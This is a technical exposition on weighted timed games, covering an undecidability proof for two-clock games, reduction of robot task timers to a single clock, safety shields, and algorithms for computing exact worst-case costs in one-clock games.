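An instruction multiplies the gap by a fixed fraction, and Min carries it out by waiting. Raising c by 1 also raises n by 1, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its size, and Min has to wait for 9/10 of (1 − x). Raising d takes a wait of 14/15 of the gap, lowering c takes 3/5, lowering d takes 2/5, and finding that a counter is 0 takes 4/5. A short run looks like this:

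| Instruction | Min waits for | x afterwards | Gap | c, d, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Raise c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/10 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Raise d | 0.0933 | 0.99333 | 1/150 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Lower c | 0.004 | 0.99733 | 1/375 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Test c, find 0 | 0.0021 | 0.99947 | 1/1,875 | 0, 1, 4 |

The encoding includes the step number n because clocks only run forwards. Without n, lowering c would double the gap, so x would have to decrease. The extra factor of 5 at each step makes the gap shrink whatever the instruction is. It also keeps x below 1, so the whole simulation takes less than one time unit, even if the machine runs for ever.

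### How Max checks a wait

A guard cannot force Min to wait for exactly 0.9, let alone for nine tenths of the gap, because guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. The costs must instead make any other wait worse for Min, as in the robot example, where the best moment to commit was the one at which both lanes cost the same.

Take the first instruction in the table, "raise c" from x = 0. Min waits for a time b at rate 30, and Max can then end the game by either of two routes to the goal. The totals are

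- route 1: 30b + 60(1 − b) + 28 = 88 − 30b
- route 2: 30b + 3 + 31 = 34 + 30b

and they are equal at b = 0.9, where both come to 61. If Min waits for only 0.85, Max takes route 1 for a total of 62.5. If Min waits for 0.95, Max takes route 2, again for 62.5. For later instructions the routes have to take account of the reading a that x had when Min started waiting. If Max stops the game after a "raise c" instruction, the final cost is

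61 + 30 · |b − 0.9(1 − a)|,

so an exact wait costs 61 and any error, in either direction, costs 30 times its size on top. The other instructions work in the same way with different rates.

Two clocks are enough for this because x now equals a + b and y, which started at 0, equals b. On route 1, play stays in a location with rate 60 for time 1 − a − b, until x reaches 1. It then stays in a location with rate 3 for time a, until y reaches 1. The guards test only x = 1 and y = 1, but the accumulated weight depends on a and b separately.

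Max can also waste time during a check, which moves x away from any valid reading. But Max's location has rate 0, so each unit of time spent there adds nothing to the total weight, instead of the usual 30. Guilmant and colleagues prove that this reduction always outweighs the damage to the encoding.

### Wrong branches and Min's exit

Min could also cheat on a test by moving to the wrong state. Suppose c = 1, d = 1 and n = 2, so the gap is 1/150, and Min moves on as if c were 0. Max can stop the simulation and demand a proof. Min must then bring the gap to exactly 1 by repeatedly multiplying it by 3 or 5, and Max can check each multiplication with a pair of routes like those above. Multiplying 1/150 once by 3 and twice by 5 gives 1/2, which Min cannot bring to 1 without multiplying by 2.

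Min can try to hide the lie in a slightly wrong multiplication, but the cost is then at least 61 plus the distance from 1/150 to 1/135, the nearest fraction that leads to 1, or at least 61.0007. If Min instead claims that c is not 0, the proof has to begin with a multiplication by 2.

Min may leave the game from any state of the machine, including the final one. Leaving brings the total weight to 61 plus the current gap. After the four steps in the table, that total is 61 + 1/1,875, or about 61.0005.

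### What the value reveals about the machine

If the machine never halts, Min can simulate it correctly for any number of steps and then leave. Each step shrinks the gap to at most 3/5 of its size, so the cost of leaving after 50 steps is less than 61 + 10⁻¹¹. Min can therefore bring the cost arbitrarily close to 61, and Max cannot raise it by stopping a correct simulation, so the value is at most 61.

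If the machine halts within N steps, Min runs out of instructions. The gap in the final state is at least 1/5^(2N), so leaving costs at least 61 + 1/5^(2N). Min could do better only by making an error.

If Max stopped the game at every error, Min could deliberately wait 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ too long in the first step and finish with a total barely above 61. For the value, this is the weakness of the 2005 and 2006 proofs. In the new proof, Max ignores every error smaller than 1/30^(5N+1). Errors this small cannot add up within N steps to turn one valid gap into another, so Min stays on the machine's actual path and eventually has to leave with a noticeable penalty. Max stops the game at any larger error, which gives Min a penalty of at least 1/30^(5N). In every case the total is at least 61 + 11/(12 · 30^(5N)).

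This margin is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for N = 1 and about 10⁻⁷⁴ for N = 10. It is positive for every N, which is enough for the proof, but no single positive margin holds for all machines. An algorithm that found the value to within some fixed error would therefore not decide halting, and the proof does not rule out such an algorithm.

For the existence problem, Guilmant and colleagues change the game only slightly, adding a lower-weight exit at the final state that brings the total to exactly 61. If the machine halts, Min can guarantee 61 by simulating it correctly to the end. If it does not halt, every way of ending the game gives a total above 61, provided that Max now stops the game at every error, however small.

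### Why one clock cannot do this

Suppose a game has only the clock x. Min enters a location with rate r at reading a and leaves at a later reading z. Write f(z) for the value of the rest of the game. The total is

r(z − a) + f(z) = (rz + f(z)) − ra.

Min cannot change ra, so the best choice is the z that minimizes rz + f(z). The entry reading a affects this choice only by ruling out values of z that have already passed. In the robot example, the best moment to commit is 4/3 whether the robot enters the aisle at 0, at 0.5 or at 1.

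To simulate a counter, Min's best exit time must depend on the clock reading at entry. To raise c, Min has to leave at 0.9 after entering at 0, and at 0.99 after entering at 0.9. With one clock, no arrangement of later costs can produce this rule for every entry reading. If Min enters at a and waits for b, x reads a + b by the time Max could check the wait, and a can't be recovered from that sum. The accumulated cost may still differ, but guards cannot test it. Resetting the clock to measure the wait erases the stored number. With a second clock, the value of the rest of the game depends on both z and b, and Max's routes can compare the two.

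This explains why the construction fails with one clock, but it doesn't prove that an algorithm exists for every one-clock game. Bouyer and colleagues proved that in 2006 for non-negative weights, and Monmege and colleagues proved it in 2022 for all weights.

### Restrictions that bring back an algorithm

In the counter game, repeatedly raising c adds 27 to the total weight in the first step, 2.7 in the second and 0.27 in the third. The total stays bounded however many times Min goes round such a loop, so a game with a value near 61 can encode a computation of unlimited length. Most ways of avoiding the undecidability result restrict the weight of every run along a cycle, which is a path that returns to the same location and the same region of clock readings.

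| Restriction | Clocks | Exact value | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cycle costs at least 1, no negative weights | Any number | 2-EXPTIME | (not needed) |
| Divergent, negative weights allowed | Any number | 3-EXPTIME | (not needed) |
| Almost divergent | Two | 3-EXPTIME | (not needed) |
| Almost divergent | Three or more | Undecidable | 2-EXPTIME, or 3-EXPTIME with negative weights |
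| Limit on total time | Two or more | Undecidable | 4-EXPTIME |
| None, no negative weights | Two or more | Undecidable | Open |
| None, negative weights allowed | Two | Undecidable | Open |
| None, negative weights allowed | Three or more | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The number before EXPTIME is how many exponentials are stacked in the bound on running time. For an input of size 5, two exponentials give 2^(2^5), about 4 billion. Three give a number with more than a billion digits. These are worst-case bounds, and many games take far less time.

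Suppose there are no negative weights and every cycle has a weight of at least 1. If Min can guarantee a total weight of at most W, the solver can cut off any run with more than W cycles, because its weight exceeds W. This leaves a finite tree, which the solver can work through from the ends back to the start. *Optimal Controller Synthesis for Timed Systems* (Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier, 2023) extends this method to divergent games, which can have negative weights. A game is divergent if, within each group of locations that can all reach one another, either every cycle has a weight of at least 1 or every cycle has a weight of at most −1. The extended method also needs an upper limit on all clock readings. Checking whether a game is divergent is PSPACE-complete, so it can take a long time in the worst case, though much less than the bound for solving the game.

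A shield designer can often impose the condition by adding a weight of 1 to some transition in every loop and choosing the units of cost so that 1 is small. With non-negative weights, every run then has at least as high a cost in the model as in reality, so a strategy that stays within a budget B in the model also stays within B in reality. The guarantee will be somewhat worse than the best possible one, and the tree gets deeper as the added weight gets smaller relative to the budget. With a budget of 1,000 units, the solver may have to follow about 1,000 rounds.

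Some loops do have weight 0, such as a robot switching between two idle modes. With non-negative weights, a game is almost divergent if every cycle has a total weight of exactly 0 or at least 1. (With negative weights, a group of locations may instead combine cycles of weight 0 with cycles of weight at most −1.) The counter game is not almost divergent, because its cycles can have any small positive weight. But the 2015 proof for three clocks uses an almost-divergent game, so the exact value cannot be computed in general for almost-divergent games with three clocks. Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey showed in the same paper how to approximate it, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues later did so for negative weights.

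*Deciding the Value of Two-Clock Almost Non-Zeno Weighted Timed Games* (Vialard, 2025) proves that the exact value can be computed for two clocks with non-negative weights. The method unfolds the positive-weight cycles a limited number of times and treats each cluster of zero-weight cycles separately. Vialard arranges each cluster so that every transition that stays within it resets at least one clock. After such a transition one clock reads 0, so the value at each location depends only on the other clock, much as in a one-clock game.

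The solver computes these curves by value iteration. It finds the lowest cost Min can guarantee within k transitions, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the curves stop changing. This always finishes inside these clusters, because every piece of every curve is either part of the cost of leaving the cluster or a flat stretch at one of finitely many heights, and such pieces can be put together in only finitely many ways.

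With three clocks, resetting one still leaves the values of the other two, and value iteration may never terminate. The extended version of Guilmant and colleagues' work gives an example in which Min can halve the distance between a clock reading and 1 in each round without adding any weight. Leaving adds a weight of up to 1 plus the remaining distance. If the distance starts at 1, this maximum is about 1.001 after ten halvings and about 1.000001 after twenty. The game's value is 1, but no finite number of rounds reaches it.

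### Approximating the value

A designer who needs more than one clock cannot, in general, compute the game's value even approximately, say to within 1%. Guilmant and Ouaknine proved in 2024 that no algorithm can approximate the value of every three-clock game with positive and negative weights. It is not yet known whether such an algorithm exists for games with only non-negative weights.

Vialard and Ouaknine proved in 2026 that approximation is possible for any number of clocks if there is a limit T on the total time of every run. Their argument begins with how fast the value can change. Within one region, two configurations of the same location whose clock readings differ by at most δ have values that differ by at most

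2 · T · w · d · δ,

where d is the number of clocks and w is the largest difference between any two rates, with 0 counted as one of the rates. Because nearby configurations have similar values, Min can replace a strategy that takes a very large number of steps with a shorter one at a small loss. From this they calculated how many rounds of value iteration are enough for a given accuracy.

That number is extremely large. The original version of the robot example has two clocks, five locations, rates up to 10 and weights up to 7, and a run takes at most 2 time units if the robot has to go through the door as soon as it opens. The calculation first turns this into a game with up to 1,770,250 locations, then gives a number of rounds with more than 10^500,000 digits. Three rounds are enough, because every run has only three transitions. Vialard and Ouaknine say that their bound is far from tight.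 It proves that an algorithm exists, but it does not help predict how long a solver will take on a particular game.

The counter game also has a time limit, so their algorithm can compute its value to a hundred decimal places, but it cannot prove that the value is at most 61.

### Are real systems finite enough to escape?

Real machines run for a limited time, act a limited number of times and cannot measure anything exactly, so an engineer might object that none of this applies to them.

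The exact value can be uncomputable even when the running time is limited, since the counter game lasts at most 3 time units. The point about precision is stronger. If the time unit is one second, raising c for the tenth time in a row takes a wait of 0.9 nanoseconds, and the twentieth wait is 10 billion times shorter. Robots cannot time waits this short, nor can traffic systems check them, so it is fair to conclude that no physical system will behave like the counter game.

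The dense-time model that a solver works on allows arbitrarily short waits unless the designer excludes them. One way to exclude them is to require a minimum time for every loop. Together with a limit on total time, this makes the number of rounds finite, and the game becomes solvable with any number of clocks. The minimum must hold for the environment as well as the controller, or the model will omit things that can really happen. The game may still be too large to solve in practice. With a minimum of 10 milliseconds and a limit of one minute, a run can have 6,000 rounds, and two options in each round produce more than 10^1,800 possible runs. A solver that recognizes equivalent states doesn't have to visit them all, but there is no guarantee that enough of them are equivalent to make the game manageable.

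Replacing dense time with ticks goes further, because if every event falls on a tick and clock readings have an upper limit, the game is an ordinary finite graph with costs. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that an algorithm can solve such games in time polynomial in the size of the graph when weights are non-negative. But the graph can be very large. With ticks of one millisecond and readings of up to a minute, one clock has about 60,000 readings, and two clocks have about 3.6 billion combinations. Ticks also restrict when the environment can act, so the guarantee does not cover a person who steps into the aisle between ticks.

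One could instead model the imprecision directly, for instance by letting Max slightly shift each of Min's delays. That is a new game, and there is no reason to assume it is easier to solve.

A shield doesn't need the exact value, only a strategy that keeps the cost within the budget. Each round of value iteration gives an upper bound on the value and a strategy whose cost comes as close to that bound as the designer wants. If the budget is 20 and the fifth round gives a bound of 18, the designer can stop there, however many clocks the game has. If the bounds are still above the budget, for example at 20.3, 20.1 and 20.04, further rounds might or might not bring them below 20, and for two-clock games there is no general way to tell.

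With negative weights, the bounds may not even approach the value. In an example by Vialard and Ouaknine, Max can end the game at a cost of −1, or wait for a short time ε and hand over to Min, who can then lower the cost by ε per round for any number of rounds. Because handing over would let Min lower the cost without limit, the value is −1. But if Min has to finish within k transitions, Max can choose ε so small that Min lowers the cost by almost nothing, and the bound is 0 for every k.

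If total time is limited, this cannot happen, and the bounds converge to the value. A designer can then decide whether a budget is enough, as long as it differs from the value by more than the approximation error. A sensible designer leaves a margin above the value anyway. For these games, undecidability matters only for budgets set right at the value, and the practical obstacle to a second clock is computation time.

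## Modelling a task with a single clock

Monmege and colleagues consider one clock often enough for modelling, but a robot's requirements usually mention several timers. To reduce these to one clock, the designer lists every timer in the requirement, works out which run at the same time, and removes timers until one is left. Some removals leave the game's value unchanged, while others can raise it but never lower it, so the resulting guarantee is valid but may be pessimistic.

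Suppose a robot has to collect a box and deliver it under these rules:

- The gripper must hold the box for at least 2 s before the robot lifts it.
- At a junction, the traffic system assigns the robot a lane without delay.
- A door opens 3 to 5 s after the robot requests it.
- The robot must deliver the box within 60 s of the start.

| Timer | Starts when | Matters until | In the one-clock model |
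|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | the gripper closes | the robot lifts the box | clock x |
| Junction | the robot reaches the junction | the traffic system assigns a lane | urgent location |
| Door | the robot requests the door | the door opens | clock x, after a reset |
| Mission | the task starts | the robot delivers the box | budget |

### Which timers run at the same time

A timer matters from the moment it starts until the last guard that tests it before its next reset. In *Clock Allocation in Timed Automata and Graph Colouring*, Saeedloei and Kluźniak (2018) compute this range with a method that compilers use to fit many variables into a few processor registers. They draw a graph with a point for each separate use of a timer and a line between any two uses whose ranges overlap. The minimum number of clocks equals the minimum number of colours needed to give the two ends of every line different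 colours. This holds if no transition resets more than one timer and the numbers in the guards are ignored.

One clock is therefore enough if the graph has no lines. In the box task, the mission timer overlaps with the other three, but those three do not overlap with one another. The grip and door timers can share x if the robot resets it when requesting the door. If the robot requested the door while still gripping the box, these two timers would overlap. Ranges may meet at a single transition, because a guard tests the clock before the transition resets it.

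Daws and Yovine (1996), in *Reducing the number of clock variables of timed automata*, automated this kind of reduction to save memory in verification. One of their algorithms finds the clocks whose readings can still affect the system, and the other finds clocks that are always equal. For example, if the robot starts its motor and its warning light in the same transition, one clock can time both until one restarts without the other. Neither reduction changes any delay or transition, so the weight of every run and the value of a weighted game stay the same.

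Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give a worked example of a weighted game with separate phases. A driver goes from A to B and may detour to share the ride with a paying passenger. The single clock restarts on each leg, and the environment chooses the travel time within given limits. The lowest total cost the driver can guarantee is €1.50, with €1 spent on the first leg, at least €0.50 earned on the shared leg, and €1 spent on the last.

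### Overlapping timers that can still share a clock

Sometimes two timers overlap but only one of them matters, and which one can be determined from the model. Guha, Narayan and Arun-Kumar (2014), in *Reducing Clocks in Timed Automata while Preserving Bisimulation*, find such cases by examining the clock readings that can occur. In their running example, retold here for a robot, the robot collects a box within 4 s of the start and may not deliver it until 7 s have passed since the start and 5 s since it collected the box.

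Both timers run while the robot carries the box. If it collects the box at time p, it can deliver from time 7 or time p + 5, whichever is later. For p below 2, the limit is 7. For p of 2 or more, it is p + 5. The designer can therefore split "carrying" into two locations:

- If the robot collects the box before x = 2, x keeps running and the delivery guard is x ≥ 7.
- If it collects the box at x = 2 or later, x restarts and the delivery guard is x ≥ 5.

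One clock is also enough when two timers differ by a known amount. If docking takes exactly 3 s and the clock x restarts when it ends, a rule that tests whether 10 s have passed since docking began becomes x ≥ 7.

Guha and colleagues' algorithm finds the smallest number of clocks a new automaton needs to match the old one step by step, in both delays and actions. Its running time can be doubly exponential in the original number of clocks. If the new automaton only has to accept the same timed sequences of events, no algorithm can decide in general whether fewer clocks are enough. With three or four timers, a designer can usually look for such splits by hand.

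### Timers that the model can express without a clock

The junction timer in the box task only forbids waiting, so an urgent location can replace it.

The cost can replace the mission timer. If every location has rate 1 and every transition has weight 0, the accumulated cost is the time since the start. Resetting x does not change this cost, so x can time the grip and the door. The shield then keeps the cost within B = 60. Because the game has only one cost, this encoding cannot also track energy.

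Planning without an opponent is less restricted. *Optimal Conditional Reachability for Multi-priced Timed Automata* (Larsen and Rasmussen) proves that an algorithm can minimise one cost while keeping others below given limits. *Costs and Rewards in Priced Timed Automata* (Fränzle and Shirmohammadi, 2018) shows that deciding whether some run keeps several costs within their limits is PSPACE-complete. The problem is undecidable in general if some quantities are costs to keep down and others are rewards to build up. These results assume the planner controls every choice, so they give no guarantee against a hostile traffic system.

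In a weighted timed game, the designer can combine time and energy into one weight. Suppose a run may take at most 60 s and use at most 300 J. If each second adds 5 to the weight and each joule adds 1, limiting the total to 300 enforces both limits, because neither part can be negative. But it also excludes some runs that meet both limits. For example, a run that takes 40 s and uses 150 J has a weight of 5 × 40 + 150 = 350.

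### Dropping a timer conservatively

If two timers remain, the designer can drop one in a way that never makes the guarantee too optimistic. Let G be a game with clocks x and y, and build a one-clock game G′ as follows:

1. In the guards of Max's transitions, delete every condition on y.
2. Delete every transition of Min's whose guard tests y.
3. Delete the resets of y, and leave all rates and weights as they are.

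Max gains options and Min loses some, so the value can only rise. To prove this, take any strategy σ′ for Min in G′ and let Min follow it in G, ignoring y. Every move that σ′ gives is legal in G, because none of Min's remaining moves tests y. Every move that Max can make in G is also legal in G′, because Max has only lost conditions. Each run of G in which Min follows σ′ is therefore also a run of G′, with the same delays and transitions and so the same cost. The worst case in G cannot exceed the worst case in G′, and since this is true of every σ′,

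Val_G(ℓ, x, y) ≤ Val_G′(ℓ, x) for every y.

If one of Min's locations has no moves left, the designer can follow Guilmant and colleagues and add a transition to a sink, a location from which Min cannot reach the goal. The value there is infinite, and the inequality still holds.

If the value of G′ is below the budget, Min has a strategy that stays within the budget in both G′ and G. The shield can follow this strategy without measuring y.

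The argument adapts a known one to weighted games. Chatain, David and Larsen (2008), in *Playing Games with Timed Games*, proved that a controller for an abstract game also works in the real one if the real controller can copy the abstract controller's moves and can wait whenever the abstract one can, and if the abstract environment can copy the real environment's moves. Dima, Hammami and colleagues (2024), in *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation*, proved a turn-based version. Neither result covers costs, and Dima and colleagues let a copied move take a different delay from the original, which could change the cost. In the reduction from G to G′, a copied move takes the same delay as the original.

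A small example shows how pessimistic the result can be. A robot waits below a loading platform at a cost of 1 per second. It can go up by a ramp at a cost of 8 or by a lift at a cost of 3, but the lift must rest for at least 2 s after each use. The lift has just stopped, so y = 0.

- In the real game, the robot waits 2 s and takes the lift, for a total of 5.
- Dropping y deletes the lift move, so the value rises to 8.
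- If there is no ramp, the value in the model is infinite, although the real value is still 5.

Reversing how the two players are treated gives a lower bound on the value, provided that Max always has a move left. Here Min could take the lift at once for 3, so the real value lies between 3 and 8. The designer can also try keeping y and dropping x. Both reductions give valid upper bounds, so the smaller bound can serve as the guarantee.

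### Replacing a guard instead of deleting it

Often x gives some information about y, which the designer can use to keep more of the game. The proof still works if Min's new guard on x implies the old one and the old guard on each of Max's moves implies the new one. These implications need to hold only in configurations reachable when Min keeps to the model's moves.

Suppose that x restarts when the robot arrives at the lift, and that the lift stopped at some earlier, unknown time. Then y ≥ x, so the guard x ≥ 2 ensures that y ≥ 2. With this guard, the robot accumulates a weight of at most 5 from its arrival, whereas the real value is between 3 and 5, depending on how long the lift has already rested. For Max, suppose a door opens within 5 s of a request and the robot always sends the request by x = 10. The model can then include the constraint that the door opens by x = 15, so Max cannot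 delay it further.

The 60 s deadline can be divided in the same way, giving the robot 20 s to collect the box and another 40 s to deliver it. The clock restarts between the two phases, and the game's cost can still be used to track energy. However, the robot can no longer use time saved in one phase to make up for a delay in the other, and it must be able to meet each deadline whatever the environment does.

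Deleting conditions on Max's moves can also make the value infinite. Suppose Max is a traffic system that can stop the robot at a crossing, but only if it has not done so in the last 10 s. A stop takes no time and has weight 2. With the 10 s condition, the robot can try again immediately after a stop and get through, so the crossing adds at most 2 to the total weight. Without it, Max can stop the robot every time, and the robot never reaches the goal.

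The designer can avoid this by making the robot try again immediately after a stop and using a separate location for the second attempt. No time has passed since the stop, so in that location the model can omit Max's option to stop the robot again. These changes remove some of Min's options but none that Max really has, and the cost of crossing is again at most 2.

Monmege and colleagues describe a similar problem with long waits, since their algorithm needs an upper limit on the clock. In a weighted timed automaton without an opponent, a designer can impose this limit by replacing long waits with a loop that periodically resets the clock. But in a turn-based game, Max could stay in the loop forever to avoid the goal. A designer using their algorithm must therefore give every phase a maximum duration from the start.

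### How many clocks a shield needs

The construction of the shield can add clocks of its own. Bloem and colleagues built their timed shields without weights, so what follows is an inference from their construction. Their light switch specification already shares one clock between two phases, "on" and "off". For a specification with one clock, the games need:

| Shield | Monitors in the game | Clocks |
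|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | One | 1 |
| Post-shield | One for the agent's outputs, one for the shield's | 2 |
| Post-shield with recovery and n fault models | Two, plus one for each fault model | 2 + n |

With weights added, the pre-shield game is still a one-clock game, but the post-shield game as published is not.

The post-shield's second clock may be avoidable. Before a fault, the shield only copies the agent's outputs, so both clocks restart together and can differ only at the instant of a reset, when one monitor has received an output and the other has not. In *The Class of Timed Automata with Quasi-Equal Clocks*, Herrera Salazar presents a method for reducing the number of such clocks. After a fault, the shield makes every decision itself, and the clock reading of the agent's monitor apparently no longer matters. A designer would still have to check the last-chance actions, where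 the shield acts before the agent does. The version with recovery needs its extra clocks because it compares their readings after a fault.

It is simpler to solve the pre-shield game and have the post-shield check the agent's choice against the resulting list of permitted actions. This check does not require a second monitor in the game.

A detailed model of physical motion can also use too many clocks. *Timed Game Abstraction of Control Systems* (2010) turns continuous dynamics into a timed game with two clocks for each direction of movement, one for the fastest possible progress and one for the slowest, so even a robot on a straight rail needs two. To use only one clock, the designer has to work out travel times beforehand and enter them as limits, such as "between 8 and 12 s".

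### A requirement that does not fit

Suppose a robot must rest its motor for at least 2 s after every move, finish within 60 s of the start, and use at most 300 J. The rest timer restarts at every move while the mission timer keeps running, and the game has only one weight, which already tracks energy.

A single clock x cannot time both the rest and the mission. If the robot finishes a move at mission time m, it may start the next one at m + 2, and m can be any real number up to the deadline. Resetting x after the move loses m, but if x keeps running, a guard cannot test whether 2 s have passed since m. The locations cannot store m either, because there are only finitely many of them. Dropping the rest timer removes every move that needs a rest, and dropping the mission timer removes the delivery, so the value is infinite in both cases.

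The designer can still use one clock by accepting a stricter requirement. One option is the combined cost of 5 units per second and 1 per joule. Another is to limit the time for each move. If the task never takes more than ten moves, the robot can allow at most 6 s for each, including the rest, and restart x every time. The locations then record the number of moves, and the cost measures only energy. This works only if the environment cannot make a move take longer than 6 s.

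The designer could also keep both clocks and still have an algorithm compute the exact value, either by dividing time into steps or by ensuring that every loop has a weight of at least 1. Loops that include a rest meet this condition if the robot uses at least 1 J per second while resting, but the designer has to check all other loops, including any that the environment controls.

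## Computing the exact worst-case cost

Guilmant and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute the value of every two-clock game. If a game has one clock and non-negative weights, an algorithm can always compute its value exactly. The algorithm outputs a curve for each location, which gives the lowest total cost that Min can guarantee from there at each clock reading. Exact computation is possible because a reset always returns the single clock to the same reading, so play can resume from only finitely many configurations. Between resets the clock only moves forward, so the solver can compute the curves backward from the latest reading.

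### Why Min never needs to repeat a reset

Just after a reset, the clock is at 0, so the configuration is (ℓ, 0), where ℓ is the location just entered. A game with ten locations therefore has at most ten such configurations. With two clocks, there can be infinitely many, because when one is reset the other can have any non-negative real value.

Suppose Min has a strategy that guarantees a total cost of at most 20, and that in one run a reset leads into ℓ when the cost so far is 5, and again when it is 8. From the second reset, the strategy must guarantee a further cost of at most 12, whatever Max does. The configuration is the same after both resets, so Min could have continued this way from the first one, for a total of at most 17. Going from ℓ back to ℓ could help Min only if it lowered the cost, which is impossible with non-negative weights.

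If Min plays a memoryless strategy and Max can bring play back to (ℓ, 0) once, Max can repeat this forever, and the cost is infinite. A memoryless strategy that guarantees a finite cost therefore never allows two resets into the same location.

Bouyer and colleagues use this in their 2006 proof to remove resets from loops. If the game has n resetting transitions, they make n + 1 copies of it. Each reset moves play to the next copy, and a reset in the last copy leads to a sink with infinite cost, because by then play has used some resetting transition twice. The solver computes the values in the last copy first, so it can treat a reset in the copy before as an exit with a known cost. In the box task from the previous section, only the door request resets the clock, so two copies are enough.

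### How waiting changes a cost curve

Suppose Min is in a location with rate c, the clock runs up to 1, and s(z) is the lowest cost of leaving at reading z. Then

Val(x) = min over x ≤ z ≤ 1 of ( c(z − x) + s(z) ).

If Max owns the location, the minimum becomes a maximum. *Two-Player Reachability-Price Games on Single-Clock Timed Automata* (Rutkowski, 2011) shows that the resulting curve consists of pieces of s and new straight pieces of slope −c. No piece falls more slowly than c, because Max would rather wait and add c to the cost per unit of time. When Min owns the location, c is instead the upper limit on how fast a piece can fall, because Min would rather wait and incur that cost.

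For example, suppose the rate is 2 and the cost of leaving is 4 − x up to x = 0.5. After that, the cost of leaving falls by 5 per unit, from 3.5 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 1.

- If Max owns the location, leaving at x = 0 yields 4, but waiting until 0.5 yields 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. The value is 4.5 − 2x up to x = 0.5, and from there Max leaves at once.
- If Min owns it, the steep fall at the end is worth waiting for from any reading, and the value is 2(1 − x) + 1 = 3 − 2x throughout.

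### Removing the location with the lowest rate

The formula is enough when play cannot return to a location. In a loop it is circular, because the cost of leaving Min's location may depend on the cost at one of Max's locations, which depends in turn on the cost at Min's. Bouyer and colleagues avoid this circularity by removing locations one at a time.

Before removing the resets, the method limits the clock to readings between 0 and 1 by storing its whole-number part in the location. The delivery robot's aisle becomes two locations, one for readings from 0 to 1 and one for 1 to 2. A reading of 1.3 in the original game becomes 0.3 in the second aisle. When the clock reaches 1 in the first aisle, it restarts at 0 and play moves to the second. Guards shift down by the whole number stored in their location.

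These restarts count as resets, so they add to the number of copies. The four locations in the robot example (the aisle, the junction and the two lanes) become eight, with four restarts between them, so the five copies contain 40 locations. For simplicity, the published proof leaves out weights on transitions, but adding them requires only a slight adaptation.

The solver next groups the locations that can reach one another and starts with the groups nearest the goal. Each group now contains no resets, and every exit from it has a known cost curve. Among the locations where time may pass, the solver picks a location q with the lowest rate, c. The next step depends on which player owns q.

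If Min owns q, Min needs to wait there only once. Suppose q's rate c is 1 and a run waits in q from 0.1 to 0.2, spends 0.3 time units elsewhere at rate 3, and returns to q at 0.5. The detour costs 0.9, while staying in q from 0.2 to 0.5 costs 0.3 and leads to the same configuration. Bouyer, Larsen and colleagues (2006) give this reason for the next construction in *Almost-Optimal Strategies in Priced Timed Games*, the slides of a talk on the proof. They make two copies of the rest of the group, one for play before the visit to q and one for play after it, with q alone in between. In the second copy, returning to q has infinite cost. Each remaining group has one location fewer.

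The argument works only for the lowest rate. *A Faster Algorithm for Solving One-Clock Priced Timed Games* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2012) gives a game in which optimal play waits in one of Min's locations until x = 1/3, waits in one of Max's until x = 2/3, and then returns to the same Min location until x = 1. In larger games of this type, the number of returns grows with the number of locations.

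If Max owns q, the reasoning is reversed. Waiting in q adds less to the cost than waiting anywhere else, so Max usually prefers to wait somewhere else. The solver therefore makes q urgent and solves the resulting game, which has one location fewer where time can pass. The result may be too low, since Max sometimes does gain by waiting in q. To correct it, the solver does the following:

1. Read q's curve from x = 1 backwards until a piece falls more slowly than c.
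2. Replace that piece with a line of slope −c. Along it, Max waits in q until the piece ends, as in the example with rate 2.
3. Treat q as an exit with this known cost, and recalculate the other locations' curves on the same stretch.
4. Make q urgent again to the left of the stretch, and repeat.

The procedure stops because no location in the group has a rate below c. A piece that falls more slowly than c must therefore come from an exit's cost curve, and these curves have finitely many pieces.

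Removing locations in this way eventually leaves either a single location of Min's, for which the formula gives the value, or urgent locations of Max's. If the urgent locations form a loop, Max can stay in it forever, so the value is infinite. A single urgent location has the value of its highest-cost exit. Rutkowski later replaced the two copies in Min's case with a step-by-step procedure similar to the one for Max, which greatly lowered the bound on the running time.

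### The theorem, and why ε cannot always be zero

Bouyer and colleagues' theorem covers every one-clock game with non-negative weights:

- The value function of each location is computable and piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of straight pieces. There are finitely many of them.
- For every ε > 0, an algorithm can compute a memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from every configuration.

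The curves are continuous between whole numbers but can jump at whole numbers, because guards can change there.

They also prove that the number of clock intervals in the strategy has a bound N that does not depend on ε. Asking for more precision may move the ends of the intervals, but the table the shield stores never exceeds a fixed size. In one of their examples, the strategy for a location with rate 4 has three intervals. Min takes an exit with a known cost before x = 0.4, waits from 0.4 to 0.5, and moves to one of Max's locations from 0.5 on.

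Because the bound is fixed, value iteration, which allows Min one more transition in each round, also always finishes on these games. With one clock, there are ε-optimal strategies that reach the goal in at most N times as many steps as there are locations, whatever the value of ε. After that many rounds, the computed cost is within ε of the game's value for every ε > 0, so the two are equal. In the three-clock game from the section on undecidability, where Min could keep halving a distance, no number of rounds was enough.

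An ε of zero is not always possible, as in the opening section's game with a total of 1 + 9δ. In another of Bouyer and colleagues' examples, an optimal strategy exists but needs memory. Max starts at x = 0 in a location with rate 2 and has two options:

- Stay until x = 1 and end the game, for a total of 2.
- At some time t < 1, reset the clock and hand over to Min. Min must then wait for some positive time δ at rate 1 before reaching the goal, for a total of 2t + δ.

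Min can keep the total to at most 2 by waiting δ = 1 − t, which makes the total 1 + t. But the reset has erased t, so a memoryless strategy has to use the same δ every time. Max can then push the total above 2 by handing over late enough. With δ = 0.01, the total stays below 2.01, so the memoryless strategy is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01.

The accumulated cost at the handover is 2t, so a controller that tracks cost can recover t. Bouyer and colleagues showed in 2004 that, if an optimal strategy exists, one can construct an optimal strategy that depends only on the current configuration and the accumulated cost. For a shield, a small ε is normally the simpler choice.

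Both games rely on a guard that requires a positive wait. Hansen and colleagues proved that simple games, which have no guards or resets and run from time 0 to time 1, always have optimal memoryless strategies and continuous value functions.

### Sweeping back from time 1

Hansen and colleagues' algorithm reduces any one-clock game with non-negative weights to a series of at most (n + 1)(2m + 1) simple games, where n is the number of locations and m is the number of transitions in the original game.

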